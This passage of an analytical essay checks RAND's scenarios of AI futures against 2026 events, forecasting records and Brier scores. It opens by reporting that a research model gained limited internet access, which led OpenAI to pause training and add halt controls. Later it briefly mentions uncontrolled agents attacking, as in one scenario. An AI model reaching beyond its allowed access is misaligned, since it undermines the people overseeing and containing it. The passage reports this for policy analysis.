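OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company said that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

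The incident led to restraint, but only at one company and for 11 days. It was much milder than the accident that leads to a treaty in the Corked Bottle. Its lasting effect was safer training procedures, which may help OpenAI continue its work.

The calls to slow down also depart from the order of events in the final version of the Corked Bottle, where they follow an accident. People instead asked for restraint because of what they expected, as in the scenario's early draft. In July, two months before the pause, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September. In November, he proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next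 one, but he opposed a general pause.

AI systems have passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks meant to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone has changed policy dramatically. RAND gives this as a reason to doubt that impressive capabilities alone will lead to a treaty. An accident with many victims might have a different effect, so the judgment is "unclear" rather than "failing".

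### The cryptography findings

An attacker who could break the encryption that protects banks and governments would have the kind of advantage the New '90s assumes. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers, with results that an internal Claude model had found. One describes a new attack, a faster quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems.

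A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that the attack doesn't break the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, though the panel expects the attack to improve. On December 3, NIST, the US standards agency, said it remained confident in its standards. Anthropic also disclosed the attack to everyone at once, and a state gains much more from a flaw that its rivals don't know about.

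Secret findings are therefore more worrying. According to The Record's December article *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, British officials said that separate, unpublished discoveries concerned cryptography now in use. US officials urged a faster switch to newer methods because of those discoveries, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Outsiders can't yet tell whether the discoveries would let one country read or disrupt another's communications before the other could change its encryption.

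Even a serious flaw is not enough to make a decisive weapon. Sulmeyer says that, besides the shortage of experts, strategic cyberattacks are difficult because attackers have trouble predicting the effects of their operations and complex classification rules hinder them. The unpredictability alone would be a good reason not to start a war with such a weapon.

### Taiwan and the use of force

Mushroom Cloud Computing assumes that China fears permanent decline and considers using force, perhaps against Taiwan. Most public evidence from 2026 suggests otherwise. In their annual assessment, quoted in The Week's *What would happen if China invaded Taiwan?*, US intelligence agencies judged that Chinese leaders had no current plan to invade in 2027, the year by which Xi Jinping reportedly wanted the army to be ready. The article also cites *The Economist*'s warning that politicized agencies might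 have an incentive to play down the threat.

*Where There Is No Will, There Is No Way*, published in March 2026 by the Estonian think tank ICDS, also judged the threat lower than it had been a few months earlier. It cited Taiwan's domestic politics and changes in China's military leadership. In January, China's defense ministry had announced investigations of two of the country's most senior generals, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli.

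China could use force without invading. Wuthnow (2026), in *China's Use of Force on Taiwan*, notes that the US Defense Department thinks China can already blockade Taiwan or carry out a punitive missile strike, and asks why it hasn't. *China's Taiwan Tryst and The 2027 Question* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, describes China's options as a series of increasingly coercive steps meant to win without landing on the island. It argues that the main limits on an invasion are access to ports and keeping troops supplied, more than the landing itself.

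Taiwan is a poor signpost because ports and supplies have little to do with AI. The dispute dates from 1949, so even an invasion wouldn't show that fear of American AGI had caused it. It would be better evidence if Chinese leaders linked a threat against Taiwan to their access to chips or to an American lead in AI. RAND researchers examined six ways AI could cause a major war and concluded that none was likely to trigger one directly. Leaders tend to manage crises instead of escalating them, and nuclear deterrence discourages aggression.

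China also has less reason to fear permanent inferiority while its models stay close to America's. The spread of advanced AI may therefore be one reason nobody seems to be considering using force over it. If an American lab pulled far ahead and kept its model to itself, ownership could become concentrated again and the danger of an attack could grow.

### Forecasts that events can score

None of these events confirms or refutes the eight futures. Pavel and colleagues did not assign the futures probabilities, so a 1 percent chance of the New '90s and a 40 percent chance would both be compatible with what happened in 2026. Numerical forecasts can be checked against events much more directly.

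The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked analysts, subject-matter experts and members of the public to estimate the probability of events in technology, policy and world affairs. It grew out of Foretell, a Georgetown University project, and its successor INFER at the University of Maryland. In May 2025, RAND (2025) said the initiative aimed to become the world's leading crowdsourced forecasting enterprise on policy questions, but it has since closed. Its archive records 200,901 forecasts by 3,433 people and 409 published questions, of which 298 were scored.

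In *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked for the probability of such disruption to critical infrastructure in any of the 19 countries in the G20 before July 1, 2026. The final crowd forecast, from 67 forecasters, was 4 percent. No qualifying attack happened.

The bar for damage was fairly low. A two-hour service outage or losses above $1 million could count, and AI-written phishing emails were enough to make an attack "AI-enabled". However, a government agency, a major security company or a similar body had to attribute the attack to a state or a group with state ties. Espionage that disrupted nothing didn't count, which excluded the Chinese state-sponsored spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which AI did about 80 to 90 percent of the work. An attack by uncontrolled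 agents, as in Robot Insurgency, wouldn't have counted either. The outcome is modest evidence against a sudden cyber advantage in the first half of 2026, but it provides little information about the discoveries made later that year.

The archive ranks forecasters with a version of the Brier score, which measures how far a forecast was from the outcome. For a yes-or-no question, a simple version is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25. Here are the author's calculations from the crowd's final forecasts on three questions:

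| Question | Forecast | Happened? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-attributed AI cyberattack disrupts a G20 country | 4% | No | 0.0016 |
| Chinese model reaches the top three on Chatbot Arena within 12 months | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| China invades, blockades or attacks Taiwan's main island within six months | 0% | No | 0 |

The second row comes from the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model built by…* (2024), which opened in October 2024. Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' choices between two answers. DeepSeek-R1 reached third place by January 23, 2025, less than four months into the period. One miss doesn't show that the crowd was badly calibrated, since events with a 30 percent chance should happen three times in ten. But officials who had planned only for the more likely outcome would have been unprepared within months.

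The cyber forecast's score makes it look more impressive than it is, because the archive gives the last estimate before a question closed, when hardly any time was left for an attack. The crowd's estimate when the question opened in December 2025 would be a better test of foresight.

A good forecast doesn't replace a scenario, because a defense planner could agree that Chinese military action against Taiwan is unlikely in any six-month period and still need a plan for a blockade. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the People's Liberation Army invade, blockade, or attack the main island* repeated the question for successive six-month periods, and an unsuccessful blockade would have counted. The initiative's *Forecasted Questions* page shows the crowd's forecast at 1 percent for November 2025 to May 2026. If the chance stayed at 1 percent in every six-month period, the chance of at least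 one such action over ten years would be about 18 percent.

### What RAND's review finds missing

RAND's review gives little space to the weaknesses of scenarios in particular. It reports a dispute about detailed stories that trace a series of milestones from today's AI to superintelligence. Supporters think such stories force critics to say which step they find implausible. Skeptics reply that a story can be implausible even if each step is plausible. The same reasoning weakens the case for a lasting first-mover advantage, which depends on four claims all being true. But it doesn't show that the danger itself is unlikely, because other sequences of events could lead to the same outcome.

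Most of the gaps the review identifies concern forecasting in general:

- **No results to check.** AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody has a track record of predicting its arrival. Skill at short-term questions may not carry over.
- **Little independent testing.** Single teams or individuals usually build the influential models, and other researchers haven't systematically tried to reproduce their results.
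- **Unreliable measures.** Benchmarks wear out quickly, and developers may train models to do well on them without making them more capable in general.
- **Effects on the thing predicted.** A forecast of early AGI can attract money that brings AGI sooner.

The eight futures share the second gap because one team both wrote and analyzed them. They may also share the last. A widely read story in which China attacks because it fears American AGI could make American officials more suspicious of China, and their response could make Chinese officials more fearful.

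Forecasters have also tended to underestimate technical progress. The review describes an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which both AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave AI only a 30 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. OpenAI published a solution to one of them in September 2026, as Live Science reported. The low forecast for an AI cyberattack was more accurate, perhaps because a discovery can happen inside one lab, while a disruptive attack also needs someone willing and able to carry it out.

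The review recommends that officials set triggers for reconsidering their plans, such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own or AI automating more than half of AI research. It warns against making the response to a trigger automatic, because people will dispute what a milestone means and the right response will depend on circumstances. This is sensible, but a trigger that only calls for reconsidering a plan is easy to ignore. Officials could at least decide beforehand who has to reconsider which plan, and by when.

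Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the review's prose under human direction. RAND's researchers corrected invented citations, outdated facts and overconfident claims, and found no sign that the errors pushed the analysis in one direction. But using these models raises a concern from the review itself, which advises that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict. The three companies are among those organizations.

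Its most useful proposal for scenario writers is to ask conditional questions. Officials can't learn from a 20 percent forecast whether their decisions would change that chance. For the Corked Bottle, forecasters could estimate how likely the United States and China are to agree on binding AI limits within a year, both if an AI accident shuts down a major power grid and if none does. Estimates of 25 and 5 percent would support the idea that an accident leads to restraint, while estimates of 6 and 5 percent would suggest that governments hoping for a treaty shouldn't wait for an accident.
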